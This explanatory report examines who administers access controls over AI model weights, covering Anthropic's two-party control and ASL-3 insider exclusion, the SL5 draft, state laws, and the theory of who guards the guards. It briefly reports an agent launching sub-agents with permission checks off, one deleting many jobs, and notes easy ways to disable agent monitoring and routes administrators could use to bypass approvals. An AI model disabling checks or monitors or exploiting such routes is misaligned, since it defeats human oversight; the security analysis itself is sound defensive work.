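# Who administers the access-control system at an AI developer

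## What the system protects and who can change it

An access-control system is the combination of accounts, stored rules, software and cryptographic keys that determines who may do what on an organization's computers. Any large company runs one. At a company that develops advanced AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the system protects the company's most valuable property, the files that hold its model weights. Weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer therefore limits who can copy the weights, run them, retrain them or change the instructions they run under.

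Those limits need upkeep because employees join, change teams and leave, software breaks, and people lose their keys. Administrators do this work. They are the people and programs that can change accounts, the access policy (the stored rules that set which account may do what, and with whose approval), or the software that enforces the policy. Even a careful policy that keeps a researcher away from the weights may not stop an administrator who can rewrite the policy.

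### What a developer restricts

The obvious worry is that someone will copy the model's weights. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief could run stolen weights on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) added that the thief could also remove the model's safety training. Most weights are stored in data centers, but at the time of the talk some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

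Developers also restrict access to particular versions of a model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A version with little of this training is useful to safety testers, who want to know what the model can do when it does not decline. In a February 2026 inventory of its models, Anthropic listed Claude Gov, a line with fewer refusals for national security work, which only people with at least a Secret clearance may use.

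Other safeguards sit outside the weights. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 has wider coverage by classifiers, separate programs that block harmful exchanges, while only invited organizations can use Mythos 5. Allowing someone to run Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5 in effect allows them to skip a safeguard. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, including Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards off and internet access. In ten runs a model acted against real targets. It is unclear how much the missing safeguards and the internet access each contributed, but the result is reason enough to limit such a version to a short list of people who can start it.

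Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can turn an ordinary version of a model into an unrestricted one. Anthropic thinks this is probably an easy way to remove safeguards. RAND, a US research organization, recommends in its guide to securing AI systems that only authorized users be able to start or modify training. The developer also sets the model's behavior with a system prompt, which is text placed before each conversation. Editing it requires no training, and a single edit can change the model's behavior for every user of a product at once.

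The system also protects the logs, which record who did what. In one incident from the blogger's summary, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster to an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. Someone who can delete logs can deliberately leave the company just as unable to confirm what happened.

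### The basic vocabulary

Much of the field's terminology comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which also lists design principles.

Authentication means verifying who is making a request. A physical security key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge, does this better than a password, which does it badly.

Authorization means granting an identified person or program access to certain information. The system can confirm an employee's identity (authentication) and still deny access because the employee isn't authorized.

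Least privilege is the principle that every user and program should have only the permissions the job requires. It limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone misuses a permission.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder called their version "separation of privilege" and credited R. Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, so no single deception or breach of trust opens the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. Two-party control applies the idea to everyday work by requiring a second authorized person to approve an action.

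An encryption key is a short secret value that turns a scrambled file back into a readable one. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key cannot use them, so the developer can focus on protecting the key, sometimes by storing it in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves closer review but may turn out to be fine.

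### One request for weights

Suppose an engineer needs the weights of an unreleased model to repair the software that runs it. Developers do not publish their full designs, and the details will differ between companies, but the controls Anthropic has described can be combined with the general access-control model from NIST, the US standards agency, to give a plausible sequence of steps.

The engineer first signs in with a physical security key on a company-managed laptop. The identity provider, the central service that holds staff accounts, then confirms the engineer's identity to every other system. Anthropic requires a fresh sign-in every hour for privileged cloud accounts, so stolen credentials soon stop working. An administrator of the identity provider can create an account or add a new security key to an existing one, and whoever uses that account will then pass every later check as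 a genuine employee. Whoever maintains the list of approved laptops has a similar but smaller power.

Next, software checks the request against the access policy. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) describes a check that covers the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, and the sensitivity of the resource requested. A session opens only if the policy allows it. ("Zero trust" means that being on the company network is not enough to get access.) The policy engine makes this decision. SecurityWeek, in a report on NIST's design, called the engine the brain of the whole concept and relayed NIST's warning that an attacker with the right credentials could subvert it deliberately and a legitimate user could do so by accident. Both the people who edit the rules and the people who run the engine are therefore administrators at this step. NIST recommends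 logging and auditing every configuration change, which helps only if the person making the change cannot also access the log.

Anthropic's two-party control now requires an engineer to justify a request and a colleague to authorize it when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. But the system stores the colleague's judgment as a record that an eligible account approved. The people who maintain the list of eligible approvers or the program that waits for this record could widen the list or exempt certain accounts from approval. Exemptions aren't necessarily malicious, since people often make them for urgent repairs. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work.

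After approval, a key service either releases the key that decrypts the file or decrypts the file itself. The administrator at this step is whoever controls the key's policy, a separate set of rules that a different team may manage.

The machine that stores the weights then serves the file. Network rules can reject requests from unapproved locations, and Anthropic also caps the rate at which data can leave the secure environment. Its models are several terabytes in size. At ten megabytes per second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes about 55 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. The network administrator who sets the cap can also raise it. Anyone with root privileges on the machine has unrestricted power over it, so they can switch off its controls or interfere with the programs that perform the checks there. If the machine is rented, the cloud provider's staff may have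 some of that power.

Finally, the system writes a log entry. The log's administrators choose which events to record, how long to keep them and who may erase them. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that a clever attacker on a computer can undo both the damage and the record of tampering, whereas a burglar who breaks into a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock leaves damage that the next user will notice. RAND recommends backing up log data to storage where it cannot be changed.

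This last step has already failed once at scale, apparently without anyone intending harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant for internal use only, that disabled the blocking classifiers on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. It also disabled the logging of traffic that the classifiers would have flagged. The setting was active from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts, which the setting did not affect. In a search of those transcripts, a model rated 1,197 as high risk. Staff set aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate safety testing, read the remaining 62, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company nonetheless concluded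 that similar problems it did not yet know about were now more likely to exist.

### Using access and deciding who has it

The engineer in this sequence used access, while the administrators involved decide who has it and on what terms. Developers' security rules often focus on the use of access, and it is easy to assume that they also cover the administrators' decisions.

The clearest documented case is the key service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which lets a customer name "key administrators" for each encryption key. They can manage the key but have no permission to encrypt or decrypt with it. This separates managing the key from using it, but AWS warns that key administrators can change the key's policy and so give themselves permissions it did not originally contain. An administrator who did so could then use the key as an authorized user. The decryption would break no rule in force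 at the time, so an auditor who looked only at decryptions would miss the evidence, which would be in the earlier policy change.

Suppose a rule requires *k* people, counting the requester, to release the weights, and *a* administrators acting together can change the rule. The smallest sufficient group, meaning the fewest people who could bring about the release by any route, then has at most as many members as the smaller of *k* and *a*. Under two-party control, *k* = 2, so if one administrator can change the rule alone (*a* = 1), one person is enough. Raising *k* to 5 would make work harder for every honest engineer, but that administrator could still bring about the release alone.

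Saltzer and Schroeder reached the same point by asking, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who do, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may change that list, and so on, in a regress that has to stop somewhere. They distinguished two ways of arranging the power to change authorizations. Each authorization can itself specify who may change it, which they called "self control", or it can be governed by another authorization in a tree with somebody at the top, which they called "hierarchical control".

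If nobody had the power to change the rule, the developer might lose its own property. According to an older AWS support page, when a customer creates a key, the key service checks that the creator will be able to change its policy later. This design sensibly preserves the power to change the rule, because without the check a customer could end up with a key that nobody can alter or delete. Least privilege does not remove that power either, since an administrator's job requires changing permissions.

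Having few, well-vetted administrators and logging their changes to expose abuse provides some deterrence, but it protects model weights less than it may seem to. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that detecting a loss might be enough where the owner could make the lost thing worthless, as an army can replace a tactical plan it knows the enemy has read. A developer cannot do that with a copied model, which keeps working for whoever has it.

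### Models that stay inside the company

Who administers access has become a more pressing question as developers hold back their strongest models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had a model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and had not put it through its full set of pre-release tests. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

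Keeping a model internal stops the public from trying to trick it into misbehaving and competitors from training their own models on its answers. But Anthropic itself told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Part of the reason is access. Selling a model gives many people outside the company some version of its abilities, including those who would defend against its misuse. If the model stays internal, the company's access policy alone determines who has them, and an administrator who can change that policy can give people abilities that nobody outside can match. Theft also becomes more tempting, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* relays the company's view that the incentive to steal weights grows as other ways of extracting a model's abilities close.

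Outsiders have little information to rely on. The think tank IAPS, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The developer would share the indicators of insider threat confidentially, mainly with regulators.

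## What AI developers and standards say about their administrators

Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about how employees get access to its model weights, but much less about who can change that procedure. Other developers, a draft industry standard and some recent laws also address insiders, meaning employees and contractors with legitimate access to a company's systems. They mostly leave it to the company to choose and supervise its administrators.

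### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post. The company keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). An October 2024 entry describes non-binding plans to replace employees' persistent, high-privilege access to model weights with temporary access, limited to the permissions the job required.

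In May 2025 Anthropic described access controls it had built that included a physical security key, a justification, authorization from a second party at the time of the request, and automatic expiry.

Anthropic expected that requiring approval for access to the weights would reduce the open access its security team had to watch at any moment. It also expected a stolen account to be less likely to expose the weights, because the thief would need somebody else's approval. Both benefits concern people who have to ask for access, but an administrator who maintains the program that records approvals may not have to ask.

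Anthropic's published descriptions also leave open who may approve. The 2025 wording was "a second party", and by February 2026 it was "a second employee". A teammate who wants the same repair finished would satisfy either. Anthropic may well have a stricter rule that the approver must come from another team, but neither description includes one.

In 2025, Anthropic came closest to addressing administrators in its rules on code. For repositories that contain security infrastructure, it requires additional reviews on some changes, signed commits (which tie each change to a verifiable author) and a designated team to own each critical path. If the approval program is in such a repository and the change is one that needs extra review, one engineer should not be able to rewrite the program unnoticed. But a code reviewer might never see a setting that an administrator changes in a control panel.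 The October 2024 plans would have narrowed that gap by having engineers define all new production infrastructure in code and the Security team review changes to it. They also called for an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's executives, to oversee the security programs.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, which met its target of 5 to 10%. The figure does not show how many of those employees could change the list of approvers, or whether any of them could do it alone.

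### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, activated in May 2025, is meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights, including attempts by its own employees. In a footnote, however, Anthropic puts sophisticated insider risk out of scope, which it defines as risk from someone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. Anthropic committed to robust controls against basic insider risk, which comes from someone with no access to those systems, lasting or temporary.

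Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is confusing because the definition depends on access rather than skill, planning or foreign backing. A junior engineer who can file an access request is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department is a basic one. The definitions also overlap, since someone who can request access but does not have it today fits both. Anthropic presumably means to count that person as sophisticated, because otherwise the words "can request" would add nothing to the definition.

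Before version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly the most capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision that amended a footnote, but it excluded nearly everyone who works with the weights from the company's commitment, whether or not they were working for a government. Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, in the same month, so it never had to meet the earlier, wider commitment for a released model.

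There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company should not promise to stop its own trusted engineers if it cannot do so reliably. The engineers now "out of scope" still need a second person's approval and face the cap on how fast data can leave. But outsiders can hold the company only to its commitment, which no longer covers the people best placed to take the weights.

Whether the people who run the approval system belong to the excluded group depends on what they administer. Someone with root privileges on the machines that hold the weights has persistent access to a system that processes them, so ASL-3 clearly excludes that person. An administrator who runs the identity provider or edits the list of eligible approvers, but has never had an account on those machines, is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition makes this administrator a basic insider unless they can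 also request access. That would be an odd result, because someone who can remove the approval requirement would be in scope while a researcher who needs a colleague's approval to access the weights would not.

If the literal reading is right, Anthropic has committed to robust controls against the administrators of its own rules. Those controls would have to be ones that the administrators cannot switch off, and two-party control over access to the weights does not by itself meet that test. On a looser reading, "can request" includes anybody who could make themselves eligible to request. These administrators are then out of scope with everyone else, and the ASL-3 commitment does not cover them. I.e. the choice is between a commitment that the published controls do not show Anthropic keeping and no commitment at all. The looser reading seems closer to the purpose of the distinction, which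 sorts staff by how easily they could reach the weights, but the wording supports either. (Readers of the policy have also disputed whether the definition takes in a cloud provider's staff.)

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) lists four updates since then, most recently version 3.4, in force from July. Under the new policy, the company publishes periodic risk reports. In the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, it said it had found the old lists of required controls "overly rigid". It kept the ASL-3 tier, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders and the definition of such insiders.

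Anthropic did change its explanation for the exclusion. Its 2025 policy left out the strongest state attackers because, it said, its model would not meaningfully add to the harm they could do. That reasoning did not fit insiders well, because a trusted engineer acting alone might gain a great deal from a stolen model. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a franker and more worrying reason, grouping sophisticated insiders with nation-state attackers and writing that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

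The February report lists ten notable controls on the weights. They include two-party control, the hourly sign-in, the limits on networks and data transfer, a list of the software allowed to run on employees' devices, and a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Each control needs its own administrator, but as described, the controls mostly limit what users and intruders can do. Central monitoring might catch an administrator who loosened a control, but only after the change.

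Two-party control may be an exception. By February it covered "other sensitive resources" as well as weights, so changing the approval system's own settings would take two people if those settings count as a sensitive resource. The public cannot check whether they do. Anthropic's footnote to this control says the company redacted some content for public safety, and no other control on the list has such a footnote.

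In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. More redactions could mean that the controls had weakened or that Anthropic was reporting their limits more fully. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer, including itself, currently meets the bar of stopping them and nation-state attackers. It is poorly placed to know what its rivals do internally, but it is a good source on its own security, and by its own account its weights are not secure against staff who work closely with them.

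Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that a security drive begun in early April had reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. The drive took priority over research where necessary, and Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work.

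Of everything Anthropic reported in 2026, this cut in standing access probably matters most for administrators, who often hold such access because their work is unpredictable. It also covers automated accounts, which can hold the same powers as a person and stay active at all hours. But Anthropic didn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the cut, and it was still reducing persistent access nearly two years after it had planned to remove it. The cut also doesn't bring anyone back into the scope of ASL-3, because an engineer who loses standing access but can still request temporary access remains a sophisticated insider.

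### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic (2026) publishes dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and as of October 19, 2026, two are relevant to administrators. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, which would harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. In October it added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platform, because it is building more data centers of its own. Anthropic introduces this goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link. A strong majority is therefore a strange target, since an attacker needs only one unfinished item, which could be a missing limit on administrators.

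The second goal, due January 1, 2027, is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic wants comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities, and it wants AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". This could constrain an administrator more than another approval rule would. Someone who widened the list of approvers would leave a trace in a system they may not run, and a program could compare the change with what the newly approved accounts did next. This depends on who administers the records. If the same small team can edit both the access policy and the central records, the company will have a better log of everyone's actions except that team's.

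Anthropic's monitoring was still incomplete in February 2026. Its security systems looked for malicious insiders on its servers and employees' devices, and a separate AI supervisor checked the coding agents that employees used. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands. A fairly small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with private user data. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

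By August, about 50 cases a week were going to human reviewers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted version. In February and March, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its frontier models, which is progress toward the January goal. However, if insiders can easily disable the monitoring, its records would be weak evidence of what those who know how to do so have done.

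Anthropic redacts parts of the public Roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It gives the unredacted version to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. Employees can therefore notice when the company misses a target that outsiders never saw, but the redactions don't keep the information from an insider.

Anthropic has considered measures aimed more directly at people with high access. Its February 2026 list of candidate research projects, now archived in *Previous goals* (2026), included a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, with defined screening criteria and monitoring. Another candidate would have required all staff, including researchers, to work with models through a programming interface and never with the raw weights. Fewer people would then be able to copy a model, but whoever runs the interface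 would have more power. In April Anthropic selected two other projects, though it may be pursuing the vetting trial and the interface elsewhere.

One of the selected projects offers a check on insiders. Anthropic built a prototype that verifies whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, and in the process began signing all its internal model traffic. So far the signing has caught one rare, harmless glitch. This kind of verification could expose an insider who secretly replaced a model with an altered copy, as long as the insider could not also change the record of which weights are correct. The other project is a prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments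 in the near future.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's stated aim is broader than Anthropic's. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards to be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)" and to misaligned models, according to a line quoted by IAPS. That line makes no exception for employees who can access the model weights. However, it does not describe any specific safeguards, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether an administrator at OpenAI could approve their own request.

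This evidence does not justify ranking OpenAI above Anthropic. A general promise of robustness is easier to make than a list of exceptions, and Anthropic's exclusion is visible only because the company wrote down whom it could not stop.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of mitigations for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. IAPS fairly cites this as evidence that the company takes the risks of internal use seriously. But the passage is about a model that escapes its controls, and a safeguard against that may do little about an employee with permission to reconfigure those controls. The two risks overlap when a model holds an administrator's account.

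Sixteen AI companies agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to assess the risks of their models throughout the life cycle, including before deployment. IAPS interprets those commitments as recognizing insider threats as well as misbehavior by models. The commitments are too general to show how many people at a given company can change its access policy.

### The SL5 draft

The most demanding proposal is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND. It grades security in five levels by the attackers a system could plausibly stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard lists the report among the guidance the company should follow where appropriate.

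The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level into a standard that a company could implement. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft, version 0.1, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker with that much money would surely consider recruiting an employee, so the draft covers staff far more extensively than ASL-3 does.

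Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five sensitivity levels according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Vetting ranges from baseline checks at the first level to verified interviews with the employee and their references at the top two. Monitoring and obligations both increase with each level. The obligations range from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to special protocols for custodians and restrictions that continue after the person leaves. Only people cleared to the fifth level may go unescorted into areas where staff process or store protected information, and even they must follow a two-person rule.

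Critical operations involving protected models require dual authorization, which is NIST's term for two-party control. "Critical operations" could cover much more than the access requests Anthropic described in 2025. It could include changing the access policy, appointing an approver or replacing the approval software. A developer that counted only copying and running the weights as critical would leave its administrators with roughly the same power they have now.

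The draft is less demanding about who supervises the security staff. The organization designates which models need SL5 protection, and its chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the secure facilities. The organization's own fifth-level clearance takes the place of a government security clearance. A company could therefore make all of these decisions without outside approval.

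Who appoints the custodians matters for the same reason. In their overview of the draft, Thiergart and colleagues mention custodians only in connection with the special protocols, and they leave the detailed tiers and vetting procedures to a separate framework document. Suppose that releasing a model's weights takes two custodians, and that the security chief can appoint and dismiss both. The rule still requires two people to act, but if one refuses, the chief can find a replacement who will agree. Two custodians are a weaker check when they owe their positions to the same person. The chief's decisions to appoint or dismiss custodians would need a second person's approval, preferably from someone the chief does not manage.

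The draft describes the five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance. It lists as an open question whether private vetting is enough or whether governments would have to get involved, and it leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to future revisions. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the contributors, though the draft notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

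The timetable may be the bigger problem. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its main use case is a company approaching fully automated AI research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that is roughly right, the period when insiders most need watching will begin before the standard is ready, and possibly before Anthropic's own July 2027 deadline for security improvements.

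### Legal duties and confidential reporting

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have substantially identical text, and both address developers' internal use of models. As IAPS explains, a developer must publish a framework, redacted where necessary, that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer should review whether its mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also report on internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

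The wider duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use would presumably cover an administrator who turns off oversight, even though this is not a case of a model circumventing it. However, the developer chooses the remedy. IAPS notes that the laws require companies to follow the plan they describe but set no minimum standard for it. A company whose framework let one person change the access policy could apparently follow its plan and still have that weakness.

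The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to "protect against insider threats", including models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage. They must also describe to the European AI Office all the security mitigations they have implemented. An official could then ask who can switch each one off. The Code binds only its signatories, but other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. IAPS considers it arguable, but not certain, that the EU rules cover models a company uses only internally.

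The confidential part of the risk report that IAPS proposes would go further than these rules. IAPS wants it kept from the public because a description of the defenses could help a malicious employee. This part is organized by means, motive and opportunity. Under means, the developer would report how much its internal model adds to what an insider could do with public models, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and how well the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. Motive covers how the company vets staff, its records of security violations and its statistics on managing insider risk. Opportunity covers access controls, the number of people at each level of access, monitoring and logging, prevention mechanisms, and defenses against people who try to trick employees into helping them. IAPS acknowledges that its recommendations on insiders in particular exceed current industry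 practice, but says they fill a safety gap.

The number of people at each level of access would be the most useful new figure for judging administrators. But a developer could truthfully report that twelve people can reach the weights even if a single administrator, who is not one of the twelve, can add a thirteenth. Regulators should therefore also ask how many people can change who belongs to each level, and how many of them must agree before a change takes effect.

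## Who controls the people who set the rules

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that four people can change the list of staff who may access the weights. The regulator will want to know what limits those four people. If another rule limits them, somebody can change that rule too, and the regulator could keep asking the same question. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and economists and computer scientists have since worked out fairly precisely when the question has an answer.

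### An example developer

A hypothetical developer lets forty staff request the weights, each with one colleague's approval. Four identity administrators manage the staff accounts, and each can act alone. Six engineers have root privileges on the servers that store the weights. Any two engineers can change the approval software, and three engineers can each do so alone in an emergency. One person has the root account at the cloud provider, which controls everything the company rents there.

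The approval rule requires a requester to have one approver, so the stated quorum is 2. The table lists every way to get the weights, including those that bypass the rule.

| Route | Who can use it | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request and approval | Forty staff | 2 |
| Ordinary change to the approval software | Any two engineers | 2 |
| Control of staff accounts | Four identity administrators | 1 |
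| Root privileges on the weight servers | Six engineers | 1 |
| Emergency change to the approval software | Three engineers | 1 |
| Cloud root account | One person | 1 |

An identity administrator can take control of two staff accounts and use one to approve a request from the other. An engineer with root privileges can read the weights on the server without making a request. An emergency engineer can remove the approval step from the software, and the holder of the cloud root account can take over the servers. One person acting alone can therefore get the weights by any of these four routes. If nobody holds two of these posts, fourteen people can do so, although the written policy suggests that nobody can.

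Closing three of the four routes would leave the smallest sufficient group at one person. Closing all four would raise it to two. Requiring five approvals for each request after that wouldn't raise it further, because two engineers could still rewrite the software that counts the approvals. Cutting the number of engineers with root privileges from six to one would surely make theft less likely, but it wouldn't change this measure, so a developer should also count the people on each route.

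### The regress

The argument behind the regulator's questions has three premises. Every rule depends on something with settings to enforce it, such as the approval software with its list of approvers. Someone can change those settings. Any rule that limits this person also depends on something with settings, which someone can change.

A company has a limited number of staff, so the chain of people overseeing one another can't go on forever. It can end with a person whom no rule limits, a rule that governs its own amendment, or a setting that nobody can change. It can also loop back, so that the last person answers to the first.

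In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) offered an explanation for why people overlook the problem. He distinguished the game that the designers of a rule want people to play, which contains only legal moves, from the "true game", which also contains the illegal moves people are able to make. Some economists had argued that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy, needs no enforcement. Hurwicz disagreed because that definition only rules out gains from switching to another legal strategy, and a player might gain more from an illegal one.

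The example developer's rules set a quorum of two, but one person is enough in practice. Administrators' violations are especially easy to miss because the software permits them. When an identity administrator resets a colleague's account, only the reason for the reset distinguishes theft from routine work.

### What a program can work out

A developer could use a program to check whether its access rules could ever let a certain person get the weights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can answer this correctly for every possible set of rules.

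They modeled a computer system as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user's running program, and each column is an object, which may be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed, finite set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a short list of operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. At the example developer, one command might give B the right "approve" over the approver list if A has the right "manage" over it.

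A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not already contain it. A leak can be legitimate, as when an administrator gives a new employee access. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would leak that right. To make the test informative, Harrison and colleagues suggest first deleting the "reliable" subjects, who could grant the right but whom the owner trusts not to.

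The same idea gives a more exact definition of the smallest sufficient group. It is the smallest group for which the right to read the weights can leak to a member after everyone else is deleted from the table. The deleted people's accounts stay in the table, since a member of the group might take one over.

The proof that no general procedure exists relies on the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

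1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell. One extra right marks the machine's position and current state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and enters others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.
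4. The right that stands for the final state leaks if, and only if, the machine reaches that state.

A program that could detect every possible leak could therefore also solve the problem about Turing machines, which is impossible.

A particular developer's question can still have an answer. Harrison and colleagues point out that someone may still prove a given system safe, and that safety is decidable for a real system because it can hold only a limited number of objects. But a decidable question can take far too long to answer. Even without commands that create subjects or objects, the problem is complete for polynomial space, so solving it probably requires exponential time in the worst case.

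Restricting what administrators can do makes the question easier. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for answering it in systems where every command performs a single operation, though they admitted that such systems are not very realistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in Harrison and colleagues' 1976 argument about how hard this case is. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a specific system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, in which the time needed to decide security grows only in proportion to the system's size.

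Most companies now use role-based access control, in which permissions belong to roles such as "approver" and administrators assign people to those roles. The question is then whether a given set of administrators could ever put a given person into a given role. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) showed that such problems are also PSPACE-complete in general, and studied which restrictions make them easier.

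A common restriction is to assume that administrative roles are separate from ordinary ones. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato write in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that a program then needs to track only one user at a time, but that the assumption limits which organizations the model can describe. The assumption would not fit the example developer if an identity administrator could also be one of the forty staff, or could promote one of them to administrator.

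For a small company, the calculation may be easy. If the rules only add rights and nobody can create new accounts or roles, a program can start with the rights one person holds, add every right that person could use them to obtain, and repeat until nothing new appears. For an identity administrator, it would add control of one staff account, then control of a second, and then access to the weights.

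A search like this is more reliable when it finds a route than when it finds none. In *Beyond Administration*, Schlegel and Amthor (2020) describe the most general class of these questions as semi-decidable, meaning that a search will eventually find a leak if one exists but may run forever if none does. They therefore designed their model to suit heuristic searches, which look first where a leak seems likely.

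The answer also depends on what the model includes. Harrison and colleagues applied their model to the operating system Unix but, in a footnote, ignored the "superuser", the account with root privileges. An analysis of the example developer that did the same would leave out six people who can each take the weights. Because the model's set of commands is fixed, the analysis would also leave out engineers who can rewrite the approval software, unless the analyst had included that power from the start.

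### Ending with an unguarded person

The simplest way to end the regress is to trust somebody. Hurwicz quotes a character in Plato's *Republic* who thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz was less confident, but argued that some people have ethical standards that rule out corruption, and enough power or respect to discourage it in others. He called them "intervenors" and thought they were rare. He said that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

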